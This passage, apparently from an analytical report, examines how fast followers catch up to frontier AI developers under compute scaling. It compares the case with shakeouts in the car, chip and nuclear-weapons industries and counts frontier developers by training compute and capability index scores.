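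The timing of the peak doesn't depend on the starting budget, so it also applies to frontier developers, whose budgets are far larger than $1,000. If a company stopped raising its spending at 10²⁶ FLOP, the gap would also peak 3.3 years later, but at about 0.024 instead of 0.20. Measured in years, the company would fall behind exactly as fast as the $1,000 follower. The timing does depend on the scaling exponent, and with an older estimate of 0.057, the peak comes after nine or ten years.

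People who only want to run a model catch up sooner than people who want to train one. The price of running a model of a given quality has fallen at least ninefold a year, so a fixed budget can run a model about nine times larger each year. They catch up so fast because a tenfold larger model corresponds to a hundredfold more training compute. But they can't run anything better than the best existing model, which someone has to train and make available. Cheaper inference therefore increases the number of users without increasing the number of developers.

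### Bounded and unbounded metrics

Convergence in loss would matter less if loss were the wrong measure. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows which other measures also converge. It is a sequel to the meek-models paper and shares all three of its authors.

The gap between leader and follower eventually closes on any performance measure with an upper limit, provided that more compute never makes performance worse. An exam score can't exceed 100%, so the leader slows down as it nears the limit and the follower catches up. For measures without a limit, the dividing line between gaps that close and gaps that don't is the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. With the growth rates used above, the leader's log compute grows by 2.64 a year and the follower's by 1.37, so their ratio approaches 1.93. After a second logarithm, the difference between them approaches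 ln 1.93 = 0.66, so the gap never closes.

For measures that grow smoothly enough for the proof, the leader and follower converge if and only if the measure grows more slowly than log log compute. If it grows exactly in line with log log compute, the gap stays fixed, and if it grows in line with log compute, the gap widens every year. Log log compute grows very slowly, since squaring the compute from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰ FLOP adds only 0.69. The leader will therefore stay ahead on most useful measures that have no upper limit.

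Fogelson and colleagues give the example of two software engineers who use coding agents and compare the same two models. One checks the agent's work every few hours and cares how often that work is correct. The share of correct work can't rise above 100%, so this engineer has less and less reason to pay for the leading model. The other wants the agent to complete the longest possible task at a tolerable rate of error. Tasks can always be longer, so this engineer keeps benefiting from the leader's bigger budget.

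They illustrate this with METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. In their example the frontier's horizon doubles every seven months and passes one hour in early 2025. The follower's budget has been fixed since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and it moves along the same path at 0.55 of the frontier's pace. Their published code gives these values:

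| | Frontier, March 2028 | Follower, March 2028 | Frontier, March 2033 | Follower, March 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task length at 50% success | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 14,000 hours | 67 hours |
| Success on one-hour tasks | 96% | 69% | 99.97% | 97% |

By 2033 the difference on one-hour tasks is under three percentage points, but the frontier model can handle tasks about 200 times as long. Fogelson and colleagues call these stylised estimates, not forecasts. Their doubling time is also longer than the 89 days that METR estimated for the period since 2024 in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026).

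Even the 97% figure can be misleading. If a company runs a million one-hour tasks, a 97% success rate means 30,000 failures, while a 99.97% rate means about 300. A measure that counts failures by orders of magnitude, or "nines of reliability", has no upper limit, and the leader stays ahead on that measure. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute.

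The number of organisations that "have" transformative AI depends partly on whether its effects come from crossing a fixed threshold. Guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon plausibly has such a threshold, which followers would eventually reach. Breaking into networks depends instead on relative capability, because the defenders also keep improving. Chess illustrates both cases, since a cheap phone can now beat any world champion but would still lose to an engine with far more computing power. If a contract always goes to the best model, the leader can win it with a tiny advantage, even on a measure where the gap between developers is closing.

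### Who gets the efficiency gains

The meek follower keeps up as well as it does only because it gets the full 2.8-fold yearly improvement in algorithms. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tested how much of this algorithmic progress developers share. For 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, they related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to its training compute, release period and developer.

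Training compute explained 80–90% of performance at the frontier. It grew about 5,000-fold between Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best-scoring models of the first and last periods. Below the frontier, algorithms mattered much more. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% (after adjusting for guesses) fell 50-fold, with shared progress and the developers' own techniques contributing about equally. Because these gains multiply, a follower that had only the shared progress would need about 7 times less compute.

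Mertens and colleagues estimate a 7.5-fold shared improvement between their first and last periods. But their regression shows all of it occurring between the first and second periods and none between the second and third, so it only weakly supports any steady yearly rate. They also left out reasoning models, which spend extra compute before answering, and had to use outside estimates of the training compute of large proprietary models. They still found that compute dominates at the frontier when they dropped those estimates.

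The 2.8 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a statistical analysis of historical models. The paper considers whether new algorithms change the exponents of the scaling law in a way that helps large training runs more than small ones, and finds this effect negligible in its data.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reached a different answer by experiment. They trained transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network, at a range of small sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they estimated that the move from LSTMs to early transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. But at 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten years of algorithmic progress might have produced only a 20-fold gain in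 total, less than the 32-fold gain they expect from hardware.

A twentyfold gain over ten years is 1.35-fold a year. Using that rate instead of 2.8 in the lag formula lowers *g* from 3.92 to 1.89 and raises the lag for a 100-fold difference in spending from 3.4 years to 7.2. This is an extreme case, because even the $1,000 follower starts with 10,000 times as much compute as 10¹⁶ FLOP. The experiments also used no model above about 30 million parameters, and the large factors come from extrapolation. Still, followers with small budgets gain less than an average rate of progress measured on large models implies.

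Developers with small budgets might do better if nobody could keep scaling up. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because companies kept enlarging their runs. A long shortage of compute could then lead researchers to look for ways to get more from small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Nobody has tested this at the frontier, but it is a reason why a long timeline caused by scarce chips could be better for small developers than past data suggest.

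Followers can also learn from the leader directly. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower makes progress of its own, and diffusion of algorithms closes a fixed fraction of the capability gap each month. Suppose the leader gains 15 index points a year, the follower gains 8.25 by itself, and diffusion closes 5% of the gap each month (all invented figures). The gap then settles at about 11 points, or nine months of the leader's progress, whereas without diffusion it would grow by 6.75 points a year indefinitely.

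The evidence that leaders pull followers forward is mixed. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) finds that developers improve most in the capabilities where they lag. But after accounting for how weak a developer's previous model was, it finds no evidence that a stronger leading rival predicts a stronger next model. If followers were mainly learning from the leader, a stronger leader should help them more. Diminishing returns could explain the catch-up just as well, though the data can't identify the cause.

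### Shortcuts past the budget

A follower that obtains the leader's finished model doesn't have to wait for training to get cheaper. Pilz and colleagues discuss developers publishing a model's parameters, as Meta did with Llama 2 in July 2023, and competitors or governments stealing them. In either case, *R* in the lag formula no longer matters. A follower with a millionth of the leader's training budget, which the formula puts ten years behind, can run the leader's model on the day of release if it has enough chips. The lag then depends on the leader's release policy and security. Distillation also lets a follower achieve more with its budget, but none of the equations with separate budgets includes a term for it.

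Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, is a more basic problem for the meek-models result. The scaling law describes models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text, and their loss has a floor because there is only so much to learn from that text. A model that generates new problems and learns from solving them may have no comparable floor. Gundlach and colleagues are uncertain whether their conclusions hold in that case. They also accept that a player with exponentially growing compute might keep extending its lead in competitive games. Much of the progress since 2024 has come from reinforcement learning, so the loss curve is probably a poor guide to today's frontier. The lag calculation is more robust because it needs only the growth rates of effective compute and no particular scaling law.

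### Thresholds crossed by spending and by efficiency

The equations' assumptions support an inference about timelines that goes beyond the original claims. A developer with a constant budget reaches a given threshold on a date that depends only on its budget and on the growth of efficiency. If the leader spends more, it reaches the threshold earlier but the follower's date stays the same, so the leader is alone past it for longer.

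In a hypothetical example, three developers have training budgets of $1 billion, $1 billion and $100 million. Transformative AI requires 200 times the effective compute that $1 billion buys today, and efficiency increases by a factor of 3.92 a year for everyone. One of the two richer developers is the leader, and it may or may not multiply its spending by 3.57 each year.

| Developer | Years to the threshold if the leader's spending rises | Years to the threshold if all spending stays level |
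|---|---|---|
| Leader | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Rival with $1 billion | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Rival with $100 million | 5.6 | 5.6 |

With rising spending, which gives the shorter timeline, the leader crosses the threshold with a run that costs about $13 billion and is the only developer across it for almost two years. With level spending, which gives the longer timeline, the two richer developers cross together, and the third is 1.7 years behind them instead of 3.6.

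When a developer crosses a threshold by raising spending, it needs a record budget, which few others can match. After spending levels off, all developers with the same budget cross a threshold at the same time, and those with a tenth of that budget follow 1.7 years later. Others also have time to raise their budgets to the leader's level, so a plateau in spending can add developers to the frontier as well as to the group that follows it.

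Spending can't grow at the assumed rate for very long. With the meek-models parameters, the leader's budget would reach $113 trillion in year 20, roughly the world's yearly economic output. Year 20 is 2037, since Gundlach and colleagues date year 0 to 2017. Growth would have to slow well before then, and Fogelson and colleagues expect it to continue only while revenue justifies the expense. Budgets could easily still be rising when a threshold is crossed if that happens in 2028. By 2045 they would almost certainly have stopped growing this fast, so more of the progress toward a threshold crossed then would have to come from efficiency.

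A plateau in training spending favours more developers on long timelines, but its height matters as much as its date. Dozens of companies and governments could pay for a $1 billion training run, but very few could pay for a $200 billion one. At the higher level, longer timelines would help newcomers only as fast as efficiency gains lowered the price.

Algorithmic efficiency may also improve more slowly when spending growth slows. Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest algorithmic gains came with larger training runs, and they warn that limits on compute could substantially slow the discovery of better algorithms. If efficiency doubled each year instead of growing 3.92 times, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would be 3.3 years behind instead of 1.7. The spending plateau would then delay transformative AI and lengthen the time followers take to reach it.

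## What older industries and technologies show about entry over time

The equations for leaders and followers take each developer's budget as given. In practice, a company can keep paying for training only while customers or investors fund it, and in most older industries many firms eventually ran out of both. The wait from 2026 to 2045 is 19 years, and two industries lost most of their firms in less time. The number of American car makers fell from 272 to 44 in 18 years, and the number of companies making the most advanced logic chips fell from more than 20 to three in about 17 years. The number of states with nuclear weapons instead rose from one to five in the first 19 years, but it rose by only four in the next 62.

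### Entry and shakeout

In 1982 the economists Michael Gort and Steven Klepper published a study of 46 new products. The number of producers typically rose, levelled off and then fell sharply in what economists call a shakeout, even though output usually kept growing. Gort and Klepper divided a product's life into five stages by net entry, the yearly change in the number of firms: a few initial sellers, a rush of entrants, a plateau, the shakeout and a long stable period (Agarwal and Gort, 1996). In a later test, Agarwal (1998) found the expected trends for most of the products.

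American car making is the best-known case. Klepper (2001), in *The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital*, used a list of every commercial producer from 1895 to 1966. The 1927 figure comes from Ebert (2023), in *Number of U.S. Automakers Falls to Forty-Four*, and may be based on a slightly different definition.

| Year | American car makers | Output share of the largest firms |
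|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 272 | 38% for Ford and General Motors (1911) |
| 1927 | 44 | over 60% for the same two (1920s) |
| 1941 | 9 | over 80% for those two and Chrysler (after 1930) |

Entry peaked at 82 firms in 1907 and averaged 15 a year from 1911 to 1922. Only 15 more firms entered between 1923 and 1966, even though the market was far larger than when hundreds had entered.

In Klepper's explanation, research is worth more to larger firms. An improvement that saves $10 per car is worth $1 million a year to a firm that makes 100,000 cars a year, but $10,000 to one that makes 1,000. Large firms therefore do more research, earn more on each car and grow faster. Growing quickly is expensive, so among equally capable firms the one that started first stays ahead. Rising output pushes prices down until even the most capable newcomer would lose money. *Entry, Exit, Growth, and Innovation over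 the Product Life Cycle* (Klepper, 1996) had already used firm size in this way to explain shakeouts in general.

The car model assumes that every firm can copy every innovation for free one period later. The shakeout still happens, because by then the largest firms have newer innovations. Fast imitation is a main reason to expect newcomers to catch up in AI, but in this model it isn't enough to keep them in the market.

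Klepper's data also bear on the new laboratories that veterans of OpenAI and DeepMind have founded. Of 725 car makers, 145 had a founder who had already worked for or started another car firm, and these survived better than firms whose founders lacked relevant experience. Firms that entered in different periods failed at similar rates until they were about seven years old, after which the earlier entrants survived better. A laboratory's survival from 2024 to 2026 is therefore weak evidence that it will last until 2045. Chrysler joined the leading car makers as late as 1924, but it was a reorganisation of two merged companies that dated from 1904 and 1906, so it did not increase the number of producers.

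If 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, corresponds to 1895 for cars, the number of AI developers would peak in 2034 and be well into decline by 2045. The starting year is arbitrary, and the peak might come much earlier. Jovanovic and Tse (2007), in *Creative Destruction in Industries*, found that shakeouts tend to come sooner where technology improves quickly. Their explanation is that firms buy much of their equipment when an industry begins, so it needs replacing at about the same time, and some firms leave instead of replacing it. AI developers who bought their first large clusters in the same few years could face a similar choice.

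The timing of a shakeout varies between industries. The number of American laser makers grew for more than thirty years after 1961, because different uses needed different lasers and a small firm could survive by serving one use. The number began to fall in the mid-1990s, after an advance in one type of laser brought these separate markets together. A general-purpose AI model serves many uses from the start, so its developers are less protected by separate markets. A single invention can also trigger a shakeout. *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry* attributes the mass exit of American tyre makers in the 1920s to the Banbury mixer, a rubber-mixing machine that dates from 1916.

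Much longer waits can bring entry from abroad. According to the Chicago Fed's *From tail fins to hybrids*, Detroit's car makers lost nearly half of the market they had once dominated over more than five decades from the mid-1950s. Many of the newcomers were already established companies in other countries. An established Chinese developer that overtook OpenAI in 2045 would fit this pattern better than a new start-up that did so.

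### Endogenous sunk costs

Klepper's theory explains why firms leave. John Sutton, an economist at the London School of Economics, asked why some markets stay concentrated no matter how much they grow. His *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) tested an explanation based on sunk costs, which a firm pays before it sells anything and can't get back, on food and drink markets in six countries. Sutton called these costs exogenous if technology determines their size, as with the smallest workable factory, and endogenous if firms choose how much to spend because more research or advertising wins customers.

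With an exogenous cost, larger markets hold more firms. Suppose buyers spend *S* in total, *N* equal firms compete, and each pays *σ* to enter. In a standard model of competition each firm earns *S/N²* before its entry cost. Firms enter until this equals *σ*, so

*N* = √(*S/σ*).

If buyers spend $100 billion and entry costs $1 billion, the market has room for ten firms. A market four times as large has room for twenty.

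With an endogenous cost, each firm chooses an outlay *F* that raises the quality of its product. Let *γ* be the percentage by which *F* must rise to improve quality by 1%. In Sutton's version of the model, a firm that improves its quality by 1% while its rivals stand still gains 1% of 2*S*(*N* − 1)²/*N*³. It keeps spending until this equals the extra cost, which is 1% of *γF*. Entry still continues until *F* = *S/N²*. Combining the two conditions leaves

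*γ* = 2(*N* − 1)²/*N*.

The number of firms does not depend on *S*, the amount buyers spend. If *γ* is 4.5, the market holds four firms whether buyers spend $160 billion or $1.6 trillion. Each firm spends $10 billion on quality in the smaller market and $100 billion in the larger one, so market growth leads to larger budgets instead of more firms. If quality is harder to buy and *γ* is 16.2, the market holds ten firms.

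If buyers valued an AI model in inverse proportion to its loss above the floor, the scaling law in the meek-models paper would give a *γ* of 1/0.155, or about 6.5, which leaves room for five developers. This calculation is rough, and nobody knows whether buyers value models this way, but it shows that steeply diminishing returns to compute are compatible with a market of very few firms.

Sutton's general result doesn't depend on a particular formula. It holds if a firm that outspends its rivals by some fixed multiple can always win at least a certain share of the market's sales, however large the market is and however many small firms divide the rest. Suppose a hundred firms each spend $1 billion, and a firm that spent $10 billion would win 15% of sales. That firm would lose money in a $20 billion market, where its sales would be $3 billion. In a $200 billion market its sales would be $30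 billion, so some firm would spend the $10 billion, and the hundred could not all survive.

### Does frontier training meet the condition?

Spending on training improves quality, and one training run can serve programmers, lawyers and translators at once, but it is less certain that buyers will choose the biggest spender's product. Shaked and Sutton (1983) proved in *Natural Oligopolies* that price competition alone can limit the number of firms, even when fixed costs are tiny. Constantatos and Perrakis (1995) explain in *Différenciation verticale et structure du marché* when this limit exists. The number of firms has an upper limit if all buyers would still rank the products in the same order when prices reflect only the extra cost of making each unit better. If some buyers would choose the worse but cheaper product at those prices, there is no limit.

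For AI, the extra unit cost is mostly the cost of running a larger model. Buyers with simple tasks may prefer a small model sold at cost, while buyers who want an agent to complete the longest possible tasks will probably still choose the best model. The condition therefore comes close to holding for demanding work but not for routine work, which suggests a few developers at the frontier and many behind it.

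The result also requires that rivals can't get the benefits of the spending without spending the money themselves. *Managing Spillovers*, by Senyuta and Zigic, adds research spillovers to Sutton's theory and finds that the minimum level of concentration falls, and can reach zero, as spillovers grow and spending becomes less effective at raising quality. In AI, research can spill over through distillation, departing staff and published methods. If these spillovers become large enough, frontier training could fail the condition even for the most demanding buyers.

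Sunk costs can also keep firms in a market, because an owner who can't recover the price of a plant has less reason to close it. *Sunk Costs and Concentration in Homogeneous Product Industries* studied 31 chemical products and found more producers where sunk costs were higher relative to running costs, after allowing for market size and the cost of entry. The effect is probably weaker for AI developers, which have to pay for a new model every few months to remain at the frontier and can rent out their data centres if they give up.

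### Vipra and Korinek's forecast and what followed

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, applied this kind of reasoning to AI when GPT-4 was clearly ahead. They expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can serve it more cheaply than several. Training has a high fixed cost and each answer costs little, so the average cost falls as a developer gains users. Two companies that train equivalent models also duplicate the cost of training. They expected intense competition behind the frontier, where more engineers have the necessary skills and open models are available.

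Their argument implied that the barrier to entry would grow over time. GPT-4 had reportedly cost over $100 million to train. They thought computing costs at that level would not deter entry for long, but that larger models would bring a serious obstacle.

Later evidence supported the first part of that prediction. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reported that by November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that scored above the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard of users' preferences. xAI had reached the top three 17 months after its founding. Users would prefer OpenAI's best model to Google's in only about 55% of comparisons, and competition had pushed prices so low that many observers thought they barely covered the cost of running the models.

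The market could still become concentrated in the long run. Sixteen laboratories had passed a fixed level that was twenty months old, but this does not mean they shared the lead. Companies whose prices barely cover running costs have nothing left to pay for training, so they need patient investors. If those investors give up, a shakeout becomes more likely. In the published version of their paper, Korinek and Vipra (2025) still warned that economies of scale may concentrate the market later.

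More recent figures show a market that is still becoming less concentrated. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) measures concentration in language-model services with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares. The index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to about 2,090 three years later, equivalent to going from 2.2 equal-sized firms to 4.8. OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34%, and DeepSeek's rose from nothing to 13% within 18 months. The paper classes the result as moderately concentrated, although under American competition authorities' guidelines of December 2023, anything above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The paper describes the decline as consistent with Klepper's life cycle, in which case it belongs to the early part, before the shakeout.

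*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models a feedback loop in which users produce data, the data improve the model, and the better model attracts more users. When this effect is strong enough relative to how quickly old data lose their value, the market tips towards a single firm. The paper argues that training on human feedback and synthetic data is pushing the industry over that threshold. The fall in OpenAI's share is some evidence that the industry had not yet crossed it by early 2026, and in 2023 Vipra and Korinek considered such effects relatively minor.

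Training costs are a more immediate threat to the number of developers. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) describes a scenario in which a frontier training run costs $18–38 billion by 2030. If each frontier developer had to recover $30 billion per generation, buyers in the simple model above would have to spend $480 billion per generation to support four developers and $3 trillion to support ten. In the same scenario, the cost of matching a previous, "good enough" generation falls towards $5 million, which almost any determined company could pay.

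### Chip manufacturing

Makers of advanced chips have already been through a rise in costs of this kind. A process generation, which carries a label in nanometres (nm), packs more transistors into the same area than the one before. Counts vary with their treatment of memory makers and late adopters. For companies making logic chips soon after each generation appeared, they look roughly like this:

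| Generation | First volume production | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | about 2001 | more than 20 |
| 32/28 nm | about 2010–2011 | fewer than 10 |
| 16/14 nm | 2014–2016 | 4 (Intel, TSMC, Samsung, GlobalFoundries) |
| 7 nm and equivalents | 2018–2019 | 3 (Intel, TSMC, Samsung) |

A leading plant cost a few billion dollars at the start of this period and well over $10 billion by the end. GlobalFoundries abandoned its 7 nm process in August 2018 because it could not justify the investment. Worldwide chip sales more than tripled between 2001 and 2018, so the companies did not leave for lack of demand. As in Sutton's theory, the growth in sales funded more expensive plants.

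Many chipmakers that stopped manufacturing advanced chips are still in business. AMD gave up its factories in 2009 and now designs chips that Taiwan's TSMC makes. An AI company that stops training its own frontier models can similarly build products on another company's models. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, argues that concentration matters separately at each layer of production for this reason. For example, hundreds of chip designers can do well while three companies control the most advanced manufacturing.

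The number of companies able to make 28 nm chips grew while the number at the frontier shrank. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, began making 28 nm chips in 2015 and 14 nm chips in 2019, about four years after TSMC each time. This steady lag fits the simple formula for a follower with a constantly smaller budget, but SMIC's budget was not constant, and export controls have since complicated the comparison.

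SMIC also had state support, and Japan's government is paying much of the cost of Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 that hopes to make 2 nm chips in 2027. In Sutton's model, firms enter only if they expect to cover their costs. A government that wants a domestic supplier can fund one for years without that expectation, so longer AI timelines may add state-backed developers that the market would not support. Judging by the chip industry, there would probably be few of them, since most governments have not tried to fund a leading-edge manufacturer.

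### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are an example of a capability that states want for reasons other than profit. The counts below include Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons.

| End of year | States with nuclear weapons | Newcomers since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 1 | United States |
| 1949 | 2 | Soviet Union |
| 1964 | 5 | United Kingdom, France, China |
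| 1998 | 8 | Israel, India, Pakistan |
| 2006 | 9 | North Korea |
| 2025 | 9 | none |

South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them around 1990. Three former Soviet republics inherited nuclear weapons and gave them up. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb during the 1970s. Far fewer did, so extrapolating from the early entrants would have greatly overstated the number.

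Getting the material for a nuclear weapon has been harder than working out a basic design. In the 1960s the Lawrence Livermore laboratory asked young physicists with no access to secret designs to produce their own, and within about three years they had a credible one. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and weapons typically use about 90%. Enriching it takes large plants and specialised equipment that foreign governments can watch for. Libya bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design on the black market, but never got a working enrichment plant and gave up the programme in 2003.

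The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, commits its non-nuclear members not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. It is hard to say how much the treaty alone limited the spread of nuclear weapons, because American policy also played a part. Japan and Germany could probably build a bomb but rely on an American security guarantee instead, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to end their weapons programmes. The number of nuclear-armed states, now nine, therefore depends on willingness and outside pressure as well as ability.

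The history of nuclear weapons suggests that a capability doesn't always spread with time. Eighty years after the first bomb, most states still can't build what the United States built in 1945, or have chosen not to. Similar controls on AI could keep the number of developers low even on a long timeline. But companies already sell AI to hundreds of millions of customers, so governments would have to restrict a technology in everyday use across their own economies.

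### What copying changes

Unlike a plant or a stock of enriched uranium, model weights can be copied and don't have to be made again for each new owner. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in a little over two hours. The four-year lag in chip manufacturing is therefore a poor guide to how soon others can run a released or stolen model.

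Copying has a less direct effect on the frontier. Newcomers can train a model more cheaply if they have a strong one to build on, but copying also cuts the revenue of the developer that paid for the original. If copying became so easy that developers could no longer recover the cost of a $30 billion training run, they would plan smaller ones, and more organisations could afford to compete. The smaller runs would also slow progress and delay transformative AI.

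## Counts of frontier developers and models

One index, on a single day in August 2026, gave a count of two, eight or eleven frontier developers, depending on how far behind the best model a developer could be and still count. Counting by training compute gives a different list, which includes an oil company and leaves out DeepSeek.

### Counting by training compute

In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models, built by twelve organisations, that had probably taken at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Seven of the organisations were American (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and Inflection) and three were Chinese (ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu, now called Z.ai). The other two were Mistral in France and the oil company Aramco in Saudi Arabia. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had built 19 of the 33. Epoch thought another 22 models fell below that training threshold but couldn't rule them out.

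Nobody had announced such a model by the end of 2022, although OpenAI had already finished training GPT-4. Three organisations (OpenAI, Google and Inflection) had announced one by the end of 2023, and eleven had by the end of 2024. Huawei became the twelfth in 2025. Alibaba became the thirteenth, if Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Qwen3-Max in a later table is right. The total can't fall, because it includes organisations that have stopped building large models. It still includes Inflection, although its founders and most of its staff left for Microsoft in March 2024.

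By mid-2025, only two organisations had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP: xAI (Grok-3, 4.6 × 10²⁶) and Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10²⁶). Even this count is uncertain, because Epoch's range for Claude Opus 4, 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, extends below the threshold. Companies now publish so little about training that Epoch's later table has compute figures for almost no models released in 2026.

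Training compute is also a poor guide to which developers are close to the frontier. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in January 2026, was trained with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about an eleventh of its estimate for GPT-5. Yet Kimi K2.5 scored only two points below GPT-5 on Epoch's capabilities index (ECI). DeepSeek's V3.2 used even less compute. By these estimates, a cut-off of 10²⁵ FLOP excludes both companies but includes Aramco.

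Epoch AI defines a "frontier model" as one that was among the top five by training compute when it was released. This definition is useful for tracking the size of the largest training runs, but because the number of places is fixed at five, it can't show whether more developers are reaching the frontier.

### Counting by score

The alternative is to measure the gap between each organisation's best model to date and the best model from any organisation. The ECI rows below are calculated from the scores Epoch AI publishes for individual models. They start in 2023 because Epoch AI warns that earlier scores are very uncertain.

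| Organisations with a model | End of 2022 | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | 0 | 3 | 11 | at least 13 (estimates missing) | at least 13 (estimates missing) |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | 0 | 0 | 0 | about 2 (estimates missing) | unknown |
| Within 5 ECI points of the best | no reliable score | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Within 10 ECI points | no reliable score | 5 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
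| Within 15 ECI points | no reliable score | 9 | 9 | 8 | 11 |

At the recent pace of 14 points a year, five points is about four months of progress and ten points is a little under nine months. The number of developers within ten points of the leader doubled between the end of 2024 and August 2026, while the number within five points rose by one. Most of the growth has therefore been in developers roughly four to nine months behind the leader.

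Small changes to the rule can alter these counts. At the end of 2025, Anthropic missed the five-point cut-off by a tenth of a point, although the 90% range around its score was almost five points wide. The count for 2023 would be six instead of five if it included Stability AI, whose best model was a modified version of Meta's Llama 2.

One release can also leave several developers more than ten points behind the best model. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026. Of the seven other developers that had been within ten points of the best in August, only Anthropic, Moonshot and Alibaba would still qualify without releasing a better model. The count would fall from eight to four even though no developer's models had got worse.

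The next table shows the organisations in the August count, plus Nvidia and Mistral, which are further from the frontier. The compute column gives the largest estimate in Epoch's lists for each organisation, usually for an older model. "Speculative" means the true figure could be up to 30 times larger or smaller.

| Developer | Country | Best model by 2 August 2026 | Points behind the best | Largest compute estimate (FLOP) |
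|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 1.5 × 10²⁶, speculative |
| OpenAI | US | GPT-5.5 Pro | 0.8 | 6.6 × 10²⁵, speculative |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3 | 5.2 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.8 Max | 6.1 | 1.5 × 10²⁵, speculative |
| Google DeepMind | US or UK | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.9 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 8.1 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Meta | US | Muse Spark 1.1 | 8.2 | 5.2 × 10²⁵, unfinished model |
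| xAI | US | Grok 4.5 | 8.6 | 5.0 × 10²⁶, speculative |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 | 10.5 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Thinking Machines | US | Inkling-Small | 12.3 | missing |
| MiniMax | China | MiniMax-M3 | 14.7 | missing |
| Nvidia | US | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 19.4 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 20.0 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The count by country also depends on how Google DeepMind is classified. It has its headquarters in London and an American owner, and Epoch AI lists one of its models under the UK in one table and under the US in another. Of the other seven developers within ten points, four are American and three are Chinese.

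Eight is also a minimum, because the index covers only organisations whose models Epoch has scored. ByteDance and the phone maker Xiaomi both train large models, but neither had a score for any model released by 2 August.

Artificial Analysis (2026) runs another index with different tests. Distance from the top of that index would work equally well as a cut-off, but only within one version, because the company sometimes changes the tests. Which model leads can depend on the tests. In the company's test of long office projects, GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor's analysis, but the predecessor still had the best presentation. In Epoch's results, GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by two points on the general index but trails it by three on software engineering. Both companies are within five points of the top on either measure, so a count of developers is more robust than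 a claim about who leads.

### Kumar and Manning's forecast

The number of models can grow much faster than the number of developers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, April 2025) forecasts how many models will pass fixed compute thresholds by the end of 2028, and how many will come within a factor of ten of the largest training run. The median forecasts are below, with 90% intervals in brackets.

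| Models | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP, total by end of year | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP, total by end of year | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

They fitted their model to 296 entries from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch's database of notable models. It works in four steps:

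1. The total compute used for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of 6.3, the historical growth in training compute, and 3.4, from a forecast made for the scenario *AI 2027*. The second figure gets three times the weight, which Kumar and Manning call a subjective choice.
2. Developers spend 40% of that compute on training models they release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models, experiments and other uses.
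3. The training compute is divided among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in the past. Models within a factor of ten of the largest get about 90% of it, and the next tenfold band down gets about 9%.
4. The program draws models at random from each size band until the band's compute runs out. It repeats the whole forecast 1,000 times.

The database leaves out obscure models, so the medians are probably too low for thresholds far below the frontier.

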